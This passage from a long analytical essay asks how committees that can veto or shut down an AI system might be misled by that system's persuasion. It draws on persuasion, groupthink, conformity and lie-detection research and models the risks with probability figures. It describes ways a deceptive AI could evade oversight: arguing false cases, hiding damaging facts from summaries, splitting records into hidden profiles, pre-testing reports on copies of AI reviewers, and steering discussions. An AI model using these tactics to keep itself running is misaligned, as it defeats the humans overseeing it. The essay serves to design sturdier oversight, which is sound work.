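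Strict rules also block safe systems. This never happens in the persuasion models, because the persuader can produce any test at no cost and always chooses one that a safe system passes. Akkar shows that it can happen when the persuader has only a few tests available. In his example, a policy is as likely to be good as bad, one member demands 80% confidence that it is good, another demands 60%, and the lobbyist has two tests to choose from. The stricter member gets a test with which she approves 80% of good policies and blocks 80% of bad ones. The more lenient member gets one with which he approves every good policy but blocks only a third of the bad ones.

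On these numbers, the stricter member is the better choice unless wrongly stopping a good policy is more than about 2.3 times as bad as letting a bad one through. That could be true for an AI system that controls medical equipment or a power grid, where stopping might itself be dangerous.

A veto also helps anyone who wants the system stopped for bad reasons. If a competitor's false rumor that the system is unsafe has an independent 30% chance of convincing each of three members, and any one of them can shut the system down, the competitor has a 65.7% chance of success. A company worried about persuaders on both sides could let any single member pause the system for a fixed period, but require more votes to shut it down for good.

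## Whether the same arguments move different people

The calculations so far have used invented figures for the persuader's strength, such as a 30% chance of convincing each approver, and for ρ, the correlation between approvers' errors. Measuring these would settle much of the disagreement. If ρ is close to zero when real people face the same persuader, three approvers are far safer than one, as defenders of larger committees believe. If it is 0.5 or more, the critics are closer to the truth. Persuasion experiments give a fairly good idea of how strongly AI systems move people and how similarly different groups respond, but much less evidence on whether the same argument would convince a whole committee.

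### How persuasive current AI systems are

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Some participants talked, for nine minutes on average, with one of 19 language models that the researchers had instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, models simply told to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, more than those told to use storytelling or moral appeals. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

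These experiments did not include human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) added 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 6,923 participants they and the AI systems tried to persuade chatted by text and did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI system. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved participants, compared with a neutral chat.

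| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The coached debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

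The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People whose partner had made more false claims were hardly more likely to think the partner had lied.

These results make a strong persuader plausible, but other research is less clear. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* concludes that the models match human persuaders and that their success depends heavily on how people use them. It covers only a few studies.

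A 13-point shift in agreement does not mean a 13% chance of winning a vote, because it would win over an approver who is 10 points short of approving but not one who is 40 points short. Another result from the 2026 experiments is closer to a vote. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human. But these people had no duty to check anything, and nothing depended on their answer.

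The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the shift remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they asked the same people again five to ten months later. A committee that went a month without any contact with the system before deciding might therefore be less swayed by it.

### Persuading people of the wrong answer

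Political opinions have no correct answers, so studying them can't show how often people accept something false. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used two-choice quiz questions and paid people for answering correctly. A persuader chatted with the quiz taker about each question, arguing for the correct answer about half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The persuader was either the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. The researchers warned the quiz takers beforehand that the advice might not be helpful.

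| Situation | Quiz takers who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| Claude arguing for the correct answer | 82.4% |
| Person arguing for the correct answer | 78.0% |
| Claude arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| Person arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

If three such people answered each question and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong 2.6% of the time without a persuader and 9.1% of the time with Claude arguing for the wrong answer. A rule that failed only if all three erred would therefore still block most of Claude's attempts. A majority vote would do much worse. The majority would be right 58% of the time when Claude argued for the wrong answer, which is less often than one person with no persuader.

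The 55.1% figure averages easy and hard questions, though. If Claude misled 20% of people on some questions and 70% on others, adding people to a majority vote would make it more accurate on the easy questions and less accurate on the hard ones.

Claude's lead over human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about one point per question, mostly because of cases in which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stuck to a correct answer against Claude, they accepted its later arguments 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Sticking to a correct answer against a human persuader made no significant difference.

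This finding supports the case for larger committees. Earlier I assumed that a persuader had a new 30% chance on each attempt, which means that every member eventually gives in. But if catching one falsehood makes a member more suspicious, her chance of giving in falls with each failed attempt.

A suspicious member may want to question the system itself. Researchers at MIT, Harvard and Warwick studied Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants. When consultants challenged an answer, even a wrong one, the model first produced more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologized and flattered them while keeping its conclusion, then used a wider mix of appeals to logic,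 credibility and rapport.

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244. Neither account gives the share who backed down, so the study is better evidence of what the model did than of how well the persuasion worked. It still matters for a committee, because three members who each question the system separately may all feel they have checked its claims, when each has received another round of persuasion from the same source. The most diligent member would receive the most persuasion, because they would question the system most.

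### How alike people's responses are

An engineer, a lawyer and a manager on the same committee have different training and concerns. If each responds only to certain arguments, the system needs a different case for each, and its success with one member should be less correlated with its success with the others. Political scientists have tested a similar idea for years by asking whether Democrats and Republicans respond differently to the same message.

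Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, argues that when groups that disagree strongly see the same facts and arguments, they mostly move in the same direction and by about the same amount, so the gap between them stays about the same.

In one of his examples, he and two colleagues showed some people a newspaper article in which Senator Rand Paul argued for a flat tax, then asked everyone for their view on a seven-point scale. Among 860 people from an online labor market, the article moved Republicans 1.13 points toward the flat tax and Democrats 0.54 points. Among 518 policy professionals, such as lawyers, journalists and Washington staff members, the shifts were 0.52 and 0.29 points. The professionals, who are the closest of these groups to a real committee, moved about half as far, but both parties still moved toward the article's position.

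Republicans moved about twice as far as Democrats in both samples, so the lines are only roughly parallel. Coppock distinguishes a strong claim, that information has exactly the same effect on everyone, from a weak one, that it doesn't move any group in the opposite direction. He concedes that a single large experiment can refute the strong claim. The weak claim has held up better. Across 20 experiments, Coppock (2016) had already found no group that moved away from the information it received.

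Research on advertising has found similar results. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. On average, an advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects varied little between parties, between attack and promotional advertisements, and between swing states and the rest of the country.

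Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which are messages about who supports a position. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republican support usually rises and Democratic support usually falls. A committee with members from opposing camps therefore has some protection against public messages that rely on group cues, because a cue that wins over one member may put off another. A persuader who can message members privately could avoid this problem by telling each member only about supporters that member respects.

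### Tailored and generic messages

Another test is to compare a persuader that tailors its case to each listener with one that makes the same case to everyone. If people respond to very different arguments, the first should do much better.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender and politics. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* reports no significant gain when GPT-4 wrote its messages in the role of a partisan.

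*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports contrary evidence. In seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total, messages that ChatGPT had tailored to someone's personality, politics or moral views were more influential than generic ones. The two findings may be compatible, because a model in a conversation can adapt to what the other person writes even without a personal profile. Conversations in the 2025 experiments were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word message, and some of that gain may come from this adaptation.

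The evidence suggests that one good case persuades many kinds of people, which supports the critics. It also suggests that a committee shouldn't feel safe just because the system sends everyone the same report. But knowing a member's age and politics is much less useful to a deceiver than knowing which records she has read. A system that had worked with the committee for a year might know that, and none of these experiments tested persuasion by a system with such knowledge.

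### What averages leave out

The result that groups move in parallel concerns averages, so it does not establish a high ρ. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everybody moved by 13 points, or that 26% of people moved by 50 points and the rest did not move. Each person either had the persuasive conversation or did not, so nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without it.

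For approvers picked at random from a large group, ρ depends on how much the persuader's success rate varies from case to case. If the rate averages q and its standard deviation (its typical distance from that average) is s, then ρ = s²/(q(1 − q)). Even a complete record of who gave in to one argument is therefore not enough to calculate ρ, because it gives the rate for only one case.

The table applies this to a persuader that wins over 48% of people on average, like the AI systems in the 2026 experiments. The variation between cases is invented.

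| Success rate with each approver | ρ | Chance that three approvers all give in |
|---|---|---|
| 48% every time | 0 | 11.1% |
| 38% in half the cases, 58% in the other half | 0.04 | 12.5% |
| 18% in half the cases, 78% in the other half | 0.36 | 24.0% |
| 0% in half the cases, 96% in the other half | 0.92 | 44.2% |

An experimenter who published only the average would report 48% in all four situations. To tell the situations apart, she would have to test many false cases, each on many people, and compare the success rates.

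The advertising study comes close to this design. Its effects on vote choice had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across experiments. If about half the viewers supported the candidate, the formula gives a ρ of less than 0.002, which would support the case for larger committees. But the advertisements persuaded hardly anyone, so few viewers could have been persuaded together, whereas a forged test result might convince almost everyone who saw it.

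A low ρ can also be misleading when the persuader chooses its case. If the persuader in the third row could tell in advance which of its cases were strong, it would use only those, and each would persuade 78% of people. Its success rate would no longer vary, so ρ would be zero, but all three approvers would still give in 47.5% of the time. A company therefore needs to know how often each approver gives in to the persuader's best case, as well as how strongly the approvers' errors are correlated.

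AI developers can already automate this kind of selection. In some of the 2025 experiments, one model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for openly available models and about 0.6 for the leading commercial ones.

### What a diverse membership changes

People often recommend diverse committees because differing errors can cancel out. The social scientist Scott Page put this into a formula that he calls the diversity prediction theorem. It applies when members each estimate a number and the group uses the average:

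squared error of the group = average squared error of the members − spread of their estimates

Spread here means the average squared distance between each member's estimate and the group's average. The formula holds for any set of estimates because it is an algebraic identity.

Suppose the three members each use a 0-to-100 scale to score the risk of letting the AI system run. The correct score is 60, and they give 50, 60 and 70. Their squared errors are 100, 0 and 100, which average 66.7. The spread of their scores is also 66.7, so the group's error is zero, although two of the three members are wrong.

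Now the system convinces each member to lower her score by 20. The estimates become 30, 40 and 50. The spread is still 66.7, but the average squared error has risen to 466.7. The group's squared error is the difference, 400, so the group is wrong by 20. None of the new error cancels out, because every score moved in the same direction.

Unequal susceptibility doesn't help here either, because the change in a group average depends only on the average shift. If the system lowers the three scores by 0, 20 and 40, they become 50, 40 and 30, and the average is again 40.

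Disagreement does help when any one member's vote can shut the system down. Suppose each member votes for a shutdown if her score is at least 45. After everyone's score has dropped by 20, the member who started at 70 is at 50 and still votes for a shutdown. The system would have to lower her score by more than 25 to get her consent, whereas a drop of just over 15 would have been enough if all three had started at 60. Under majority voting, a drop of just over 15 is enough in either case, because two of the three started at 60 or below.

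#### The theorem about diverse problem solvers

A stronger claim for diversity comes from a theorem that Page published with the economist Lu Hong in 2004. Many people sum it up as "diversity trumps ability".

In the theorem, a group searches for the best of many possible solutions. Each member has a method that turns a solution into a better one or leaves it alone. The members take turns, each starting from the best solution so far, until nobody can improve it. Hong and Page assume that:

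- no member can always find the best solution alone;
- whenever the group is short of the best solution, somebody among the available types of problem solver can improve on the current one;
- one type of problem solver is better on average than all the others.

A very large pool of people drawn at random contains many copies of each type. The top performers in the pool are all copies of the best type, so a team of them gets stuck wherever one of them would. A large enough team chosen at random will almost certainly include every type. By assumption, someone on that team can always take the next step, so the team reaches the best solution.

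In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem needed a correction and that the corrected version was trivial, because the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. The "best" team consists of identical people, while the random team is assumed to include someone who can get past each obstacle. In her view, the mathematics does not support general claims about diversity in real organizations.

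Her criticism seems right about real committees. The theorem usefully illustrates that a team of near-copies gets stuck in the same places, but it doesn't show that real teams of talented people are near-copies or that a random team has no shared blind spot.

It also leaves out the part of the task that a persuader attacks, which is judging the solutions. Hong and Page's problem solvers always agree on whether a new solution is better than the old one, but members of a committee judging an AI system may not. If the engineer finds a serious fault, the lawyer and the manager have to recognize it as serious, and the system may already have persuaded them that such faults are harmless.

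#### Background, information and susceptibility

A company can choose members who differ in their backgrounds, in what they know about the case, or in how easily they give in.

Background differences such as profession, age and politics are the easiest to arrange. Judging by Coppock's experiments and the small gains from personalization, they probably lower ρ only a little when the persuader relies on facts and arguments. They may lower it more when the persuader uses group cues or an offer that appeals to one profession's interests. Prior knowledge mattered somewhat in the 2026 experiments, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

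Differences of information look more promising. Suppose the raw records of the system's behavior come in three equal parts, and each of three members recognizes false claims about the parts she has read but no others. If all three have read the same part, the system can lie about the other two without being caught, but if each has read a different part, at least one member will recognize any lie about the records.

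But she will be alone. If any member can shut the system down, her vote is enough. If a majority decides and she can't convince the others, they will outvote her. In that case the committee would have done better if everybody had read the same part, because it would at least catch lies about that part. A company that divides up the reading should therefore give each reader a veto, or make sure the others look at what any one reader finds.

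Differences in susceptibility also help most when every member must consent. If the system has independent chances of 10%, 30% and 50% of convincing the three members, it convinces all of them 1.5% of the time, compared with 2.7% when each chance is 30%. When one vote is enough to keep it running, the system succeeds slightly more often against the unequal committee, 68.5% of the time compared with 65.7%, because it can win over the most persuadable member.

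Some people seem to give in more often than others across questions. In Liu and colleagues' quiz experiment, individual quiz takers accepted Claude's wrong answers 46% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Each person faced about five attempts to mislead them, so if everyone had been equally easy to mislead, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 23 points. This result doesn't show whether different people give in on the same question, which is what ρ measures.

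A company could test candidates by having an AI system argue for false answers to questions like these. It would also need to have the system argue for true answers, since someone who rejects every argument would shut down safe systems as readily as dangerous ones.

### Committees with AI members

Companies can also seek diversity by adding AI reviewers. According to Walsh, the researchers who studied the consultants recommend similar AI "judge agents" that criticize another model's output and raise counterarguments. Such a reviewer could compare every sentence of the system's report with the raw records, which a busy manager would not do.

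The benefit of having several decision-makers depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Li and Hai's measurements and two papers from 2025 suggest that this happens often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match only a third of the time.

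Kim and colleagues found that models were more alike when they shared a developer or an architecture (the basic network design). But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. A company that uses the best model from each of three developers may therefore get less variety than it expects, and might get more by including a weaker model. The weaker model would make more mistakes of its own, which is a reasonable tradeoff if each reviewer can only block the system, but a poor one if a majority decides.

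In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. An AI reviewer that is closely related to the system under review may therefore be inclined to approve, even if the system doesn't try to persuade it.

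A deliberate persuader would probably do even better against AI reviewers. If it can get a copy of a reviewer, it can privately test thousands of versions of its report and submit the one that works, which it can't do with the lawyer. Three identical reviewers would then be convinced by the same text, so they should count as roughly one member. If a person and two copies of one model must all consent, and each has a 30% chance of being convinced, the persuader succeeds about 9% of the time, the same as against two independent members.

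An AI reviewer probably works best as one member alongside people, with access to records that the system can't change. A person tired of arguing might give in where the model wouldn't, and the model might fall for a strangely worded passage that a person would find suspicious.

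## Whether discussion among members corrects or spreads a false belief

The calculations so far assume that each member hears the system's case and then votes, but most committees discuss the case before voting. An engineer who notices that a claim is false may explain the error to the lawyer and the manager, or they may talk her out of her doubts.

Suppose again that the system argues a false case and has an independent 30% chance of convincing each of three members. The table shows how often the system gets the votes it needs to keep running, under four assumptions about how discussion affects the members.

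| Effect of the discussion | System needs all three votes | System needs two votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes her mind | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| Anyone who saw through the claim convinces the others | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| The smaller side joins the larger | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| Anyone who believes the claim convinces the others | 65.7% | 65.7% |

A committee that decides by majority can gain a lot from good discussion. A committee that requires unanimous consent already blocks an unsafe system if any member sees through the false case for it, so discussion can lower the risk of approval only if members who were all convinced find the mistake together. Discussion can also help such a committee approve safe systems. If each of three members independently accepts an honest case 80% of the time, discussion raises the chance that all three accept it from 51% to 99%, provided that anyone who recognizes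 the truth can convince the others.

### Groupthink

In 1972, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis published the best-known account of how group discussion goes wrong. He wanted to know why able advisers had supported disastrous plans. His cases, according to EBSCO's overview, include the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, Truman's escalation of the Korean War, Kennedy's invasion of Cuba in 1961 and Johnson's escalation in Vietnam. Janis later added Nixon's Watergate cover-up, which he came to consider his best example. He also studied two successes, the Marshall Plan and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis.

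In his theory, the trouble starts with cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group. Cohesion becomes dangerous when the group is cut off from outsiders, its members think alike, its leader pushes a favorite plan and no procedure makes them examine alternatives. Stress adds to the danger, especially if they see little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan. Janis listed eight symptoms of three kinds:

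- The group overrates itself. Members think that they can't fail and that their cause is moral.
- They close their minds, explaining away warnings and stereotyping their opponents.
- They press for agreement. Members keep doubts to themselves, take silence for consent and lean on anyone who objects, and some become "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the rest.

An AI system that summarizes the records for the committee could do a mindguard's job even if the three members barely knew each other.

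Janis relied on case studies and, according to an article in The Psychologist, apparently considered experiments and surveys sterile and artificial. He also knew how each decision had turned out, which makes symptoms easier to find in the failures. According to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, fewer than two dozen studies addressed groupthink itself between 1972 and 1998. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed the case analyses and laboratory tests and valued the theory mainly as a source of ideas. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, found that researchers had adequately tested only a few of the theory's 24 variables, with mixed results.

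Some findings go against Janis. In 1998, Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions using records that became available after Janis wrote, and concluded that political calculation explained them better than a wish for harmony. In a 1985 experiment, Carrie Leana gave groups of four students a business problem. Groups whose leaders promoted their own solutions considered fewer alternatives, as Janis predicted. But members of cohesive groups held back less information than members of less cohesive groups, the opposite of his prediction. A company therefore has better reason to worry about a chair who announces a view early than about appointing three people who like each other.

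### Going along with the others

A member can also agree aloud with something she doesn't believe. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. People working alone almost never got it wrong. In a group, each student answered after several others who were secretly working for Asch and all gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. On those rounds the 123 students gave the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter of them never did.

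Students erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and additional opponents raised the error rate little further. When one other group member gave the correct answer, students erred a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group. Errors also fell greatly when another member broke with the majority by giving a different wrong answer.

Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people in Switzerland in 2023. Participants went along with the group 33% of the time, and paying them for correct answers reduced this to 25%.

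In a committee of three, a lone holdout faces two opponents. If the system has a 30% chance of convincing each member, it convinces exactly two of them 18.9% of the time. If the third then gives in 13.6% of the time, the system's chance of getting all three votes rises from 2.7% to 5.3%. This estimate is rough. Asch's students could see the right answer, so a member judging ambiguous safety records might give in more often. But Asch's helpers gave no reasons and heard none, while a real holdout can explain herself.

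Asch's finding that an ally helps people resist a majority favors larger committees. If each member independently has a 30% chance of being deceived, there is exactly one holdout 18.9% of the time in a committee of three but only 2.8% of the time in a committee of five, because a member who sees through the claim is more likely to have an ally in the larger group.

### Facts that nobody mentions

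Members may also fail to pool what they know. Suppose the records contain two good reasons to keep the system running, which all three members have read, and three warning signs, each known to a different member. Each member sees two reasons for and one against, so each leans toward keeping it running. Together they hold two reasons for and three against. Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile.

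In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus tested whether discussion corrects or spreads a false belief, using groups of four students who chose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the same information so that each member saw only part of the case for that candidate, 18% did.

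Part of the problem is that a fact known to more members is more likely to come up. If each member has an independent 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to all three members comes up 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), while a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. With five members, the shared fact comes up 92% of the time and the unshared one still 40%. Extra members bring extra facts, but they also make shared facts more dominant in the discussion.

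In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, in which members must pool what each of them knows to find the right answer. The studies covered 3,189 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everybody had all the information. Groups made better decisions when their members discussed more of the information that they didn't all have at the start.

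A persuader could deliberately create a hidden profile by giving every member a report of the favorable facts while the unfavorable ones are in separate files that different members read. No member would then have seen enough to refuse. Requiring everyone's consent wouldn't help, because nobody would have a reason to veto until the members shared what they had read.

### Estimates that move together

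Sometimes people learn only each other's conclusions. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 people to estimate facts such as crime figures and let them revise their answers several times. Some saw the other answers in their group, and some saw none. In the groups that saw each other's answers, estimates converged and members grew more confident, but the average estimates did not become more accurate.

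Convergence can do harm even when the average stays the same. In the earlier example of risk scores, persuasion lowered the members' scores to 30, 40 and 50, which left only one above the 45 needed for a shutdown vote. If all three then move to the average of 40, nobody votes for a shutdown.

A 2017 study by Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and Devon Brackbill, with 1,360 people in groups of 40, found a more favorable result. When each person saw the answers of a few others and nobody was more central than anyone else, the group's average became more accurate. People with accurate first answers revised them less than people with inaccurate ones, which pulled the average toward the truth. In groups where everybody watched one central person, the average moved toward that person's answer, accurate or not.

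In the risk example, if the member at 50 keeps her score and the others each move halfway toward her, the scores become 40, 45 and 50. The average rises from 40 to 45, and two members now vote for a shutdown. But this depends on the members who are right being the hardest to persuade. A persuader that gives a misled member many statistics may make him the most stubborn member.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), which models earlier experimental results mathematically, argues that whether influence helps or harms a group's estimates depends on how accurate and varied the first estimates are, so the question has no general answer.

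### Groups that catch lies

Lie detection comes closer to the committee's task, because someone is trying to mislead the group. Klein and Epley (2015), in *Group discussion improves lie detection*, had some participants judge alone, and others in groups of three, whether speakers in videos were lying. According to Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village*, in the first experiment groups were right 61.7% of the time and individuals 53.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from lies, which groups caught 63.9% of the time and individuals 51.2%.

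When Klein and Epley instead combined the judgments of three people who had not talked, accuracy was only 54%. A majority vote of three independent judges, each right 53.6% of the time, would be right about as often, at 55.4%. So most of the groups' advantage came from talking to each other.

The advantage was smaller, about four points, when people judged contestants on a British game show who could win large sums by lying, ScienceAlert reports. Groups of six did no better than groups of three, according to Scientific American. Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* describes another experiment, which varied whether the discussion or the individual judgments came first. The earlier judgment influenced the later one.

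These groups also still believed 36.1% of the lies. If three people judged separately with independent errors, and any one of them could reject a statement, only 11.6% of lies would get through (0.488³). But that rule would also reject most true statements. Individuals recognized only about 56% of them (assuming that half of all statements were true), so all three would accept a true one less than 18% of the time. Discussion catches fewer lies than that rule would, but it leads groups to disbelieve honest speakers much less often.

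Other studies have had mixed results. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues list two studies besides Klein and Epley's that found an advantage for groups or discussion, and two that found none. In their own experiment, 250 people judged whether written holiday stories were true, when half were invented. Most then read between one and 13 other people's verdicts and reasons before judging again. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 67.9% for those who read 13, and fell from 61.1% to 58.4% for a control group that read only a summary of the story. The gains tended to rise with the number of other opinions, but not significantly.

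Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, tested 111 Italian students in groups of three on true and false news stories. Students rated each story from 1 to 6, discussed some stories for six minutes and wrote down their own reasoning about others. Their accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. It rose from 3.88 to 4.08 after they reasoned alone, a change that could easily be chance. Accuracy didn't improve for true stories.

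Having a more accurate partner helped students more often than having a less accurate one hurt them. Of the 45 students whose partners had started out more accurate, 30 improved. Of the 44 whose partners had started out less accurate, 16 got worse and 11 improved. These results are closer to the second row of the table at the start of this section than to the third, at least for everyday falsehoods and students with no stake in the outcome.

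### What the results depend on

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the groups started from different positions, including whether their members held different evidence. In 2003 James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read one of two articles about campaign finance reform, one stressing free speech and the other the power of special interests. The articles pushed readers in different directions. That effect persisted when people talked with others who had read the same article, but disappeared when they talked in groups whose members had read different ones. Druckman found in 2004 that mixed discussion could also weaken or remove the effect of describing identical outcomes as gains or as losses.

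A persuader that sends the engineer and the lawyer different arguments therefore takes a greater risk if the two talk. If it sends both the same report, talking gives them little new information to check it against, and they may even mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

It also matters whether any member starts out right. In Carbone and colleagues' experiment, four groups had three members who all initially believed the false story, and afterward five of those 12 people judged it false. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and people who start with a mistaken rating have more room to improve by chance. In 2006 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring. Groups whose members began with different favorites chose better than groups that began in agreement, even when none of those favorites was the right candidate.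 Disagreement kept them talking and brought out more of what they knew. If the system's presentation convinces all three members, they lose that advantage as well as the advantage of having someone who is right.

A leader who speaks first can keep discussion from correcting a false belief. In Leana's study, directive leaders narrowed what their groups considered, and in the study by Centola and his colleagues, a central person pulled the average toward one answer. If the committee chair opens by saying that the report looks sound, the system may have needed to convince only the chair. Kennedy stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings during the missile crisis, and Janis thought this helped them speak freely.

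The persuader may also take part in the discussion. In the lie-detection experiments, the speakers were on video or had written their stories in advance, so they could not respond when a group began to doubt them. An AI system in the meeting can answer each objection immediately, and the consultants who challenged GPT-4 found that pressing it produced more arguments for the same conclusion. A doubtful engineer would then have to win the argument against the system before the lawyer could learn from her. Excluding the system would not fully solve the problem, because a member it has already convinced can repeat its arguments to the group.

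### An AI system in the discussion

Most recent experiments with AI participants study helpful ones. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task, picking the best of three job candidates. Some groups had help from a language model that summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when agreement seemed to be forming too fast. The model didn't know which candidate was best.

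The model's help raised the share of groups that chose the best candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%, whether it wrote to each member privately or to the whole group. Unaided groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of the six facts about that candidate that were each known to just one member. The model raised that average to 2.3 when it wrote to the whole group. The average was 1.9 with private messages, but that increase could have been due to chance.

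Part of the improvement may just be more agreement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, and the groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously for somebody. They also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice. A facilitator could use the same tools to steer a group toward a particular result. It could leave the damaging incident out of the summary, prompt the member who already agrees with it, and play devil's advocate only against a shutdown. The system under review therefore shouldn't facilitate the discussion.

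A facilitator can also help before the meeting. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 people in which those who first talked through their own views with a chatbot that did not steer them had better discussions. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a scale of how well people deliberate, and the improvement was largest in groups that disagreed. The scale doesn't measure whether the groups reached the right answer.

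AI members can also pull a group toward their own wording without arguing for anything. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had people and AI agents describe the same abstract shape over 40 rounds, in changing pairs. When one participant in eight was an AI agent, the agents seemed to adapt to the people. When a third or more were AI agents (the share on a committee of two people and one AI reviewer), people moved toward the agents' wording more than the reverse, partly because the agents' first descriptions were similar to one another and changed less. The task had no right answer, so the study shows an influence on language, not the spread of a false belief.

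Members may not even know that an AI system is taking part. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed undisclosed AI agents in three-member text chats with 786 people. Participants labeled AI teammates as AI 31.7% of the time and human teammates as AI 27.6% of the time, so they identified AI no better than chance. They also trusted agents that argued with them less than supportive ones, so a hidden persuader would benefit from being agreeable. *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* notes that research on deception within groups is still limited.

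*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) suggests that a company would be misled if it simulated its committee with language models to learn how the committee would behave. The simulated groups in the study agreed more than the human groups they were copying.

### Real dissent and appointed critics

Committees that fear agreeing too easily often appoint a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the favored view. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues published experiments comparing this role with real disagreement. A member who sincerely held the minority view led the others to think of more original arguments, and of arguments on more sides of the question, than any of three versions of the appointed role did. People who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for what they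 already believed. The experiments measured how people thought, not whether they decided correctly, so the effect on a committee's verdict is less certain.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes other weaknesses of the appointed critic's role. These critics often don't hold the views they argue for, they risk resentment when they challenge powerful colleagues, and they can't voice doubts that other members keep to themselves.

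Lee and colleagues tested an AI system as devil's advocate in 24 groups, each with three senior members and one junior member. When the system wrote its own counterarguments, the groups' atmosphere and satisfaction improved. When it also reworded and passed on the junior member's objections to hide their source, the junior member participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. In an earlier study of an AI devil's advocate, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member said the system had helped them feel less alone in disagreeing, though its effect on the decisions was subtle.

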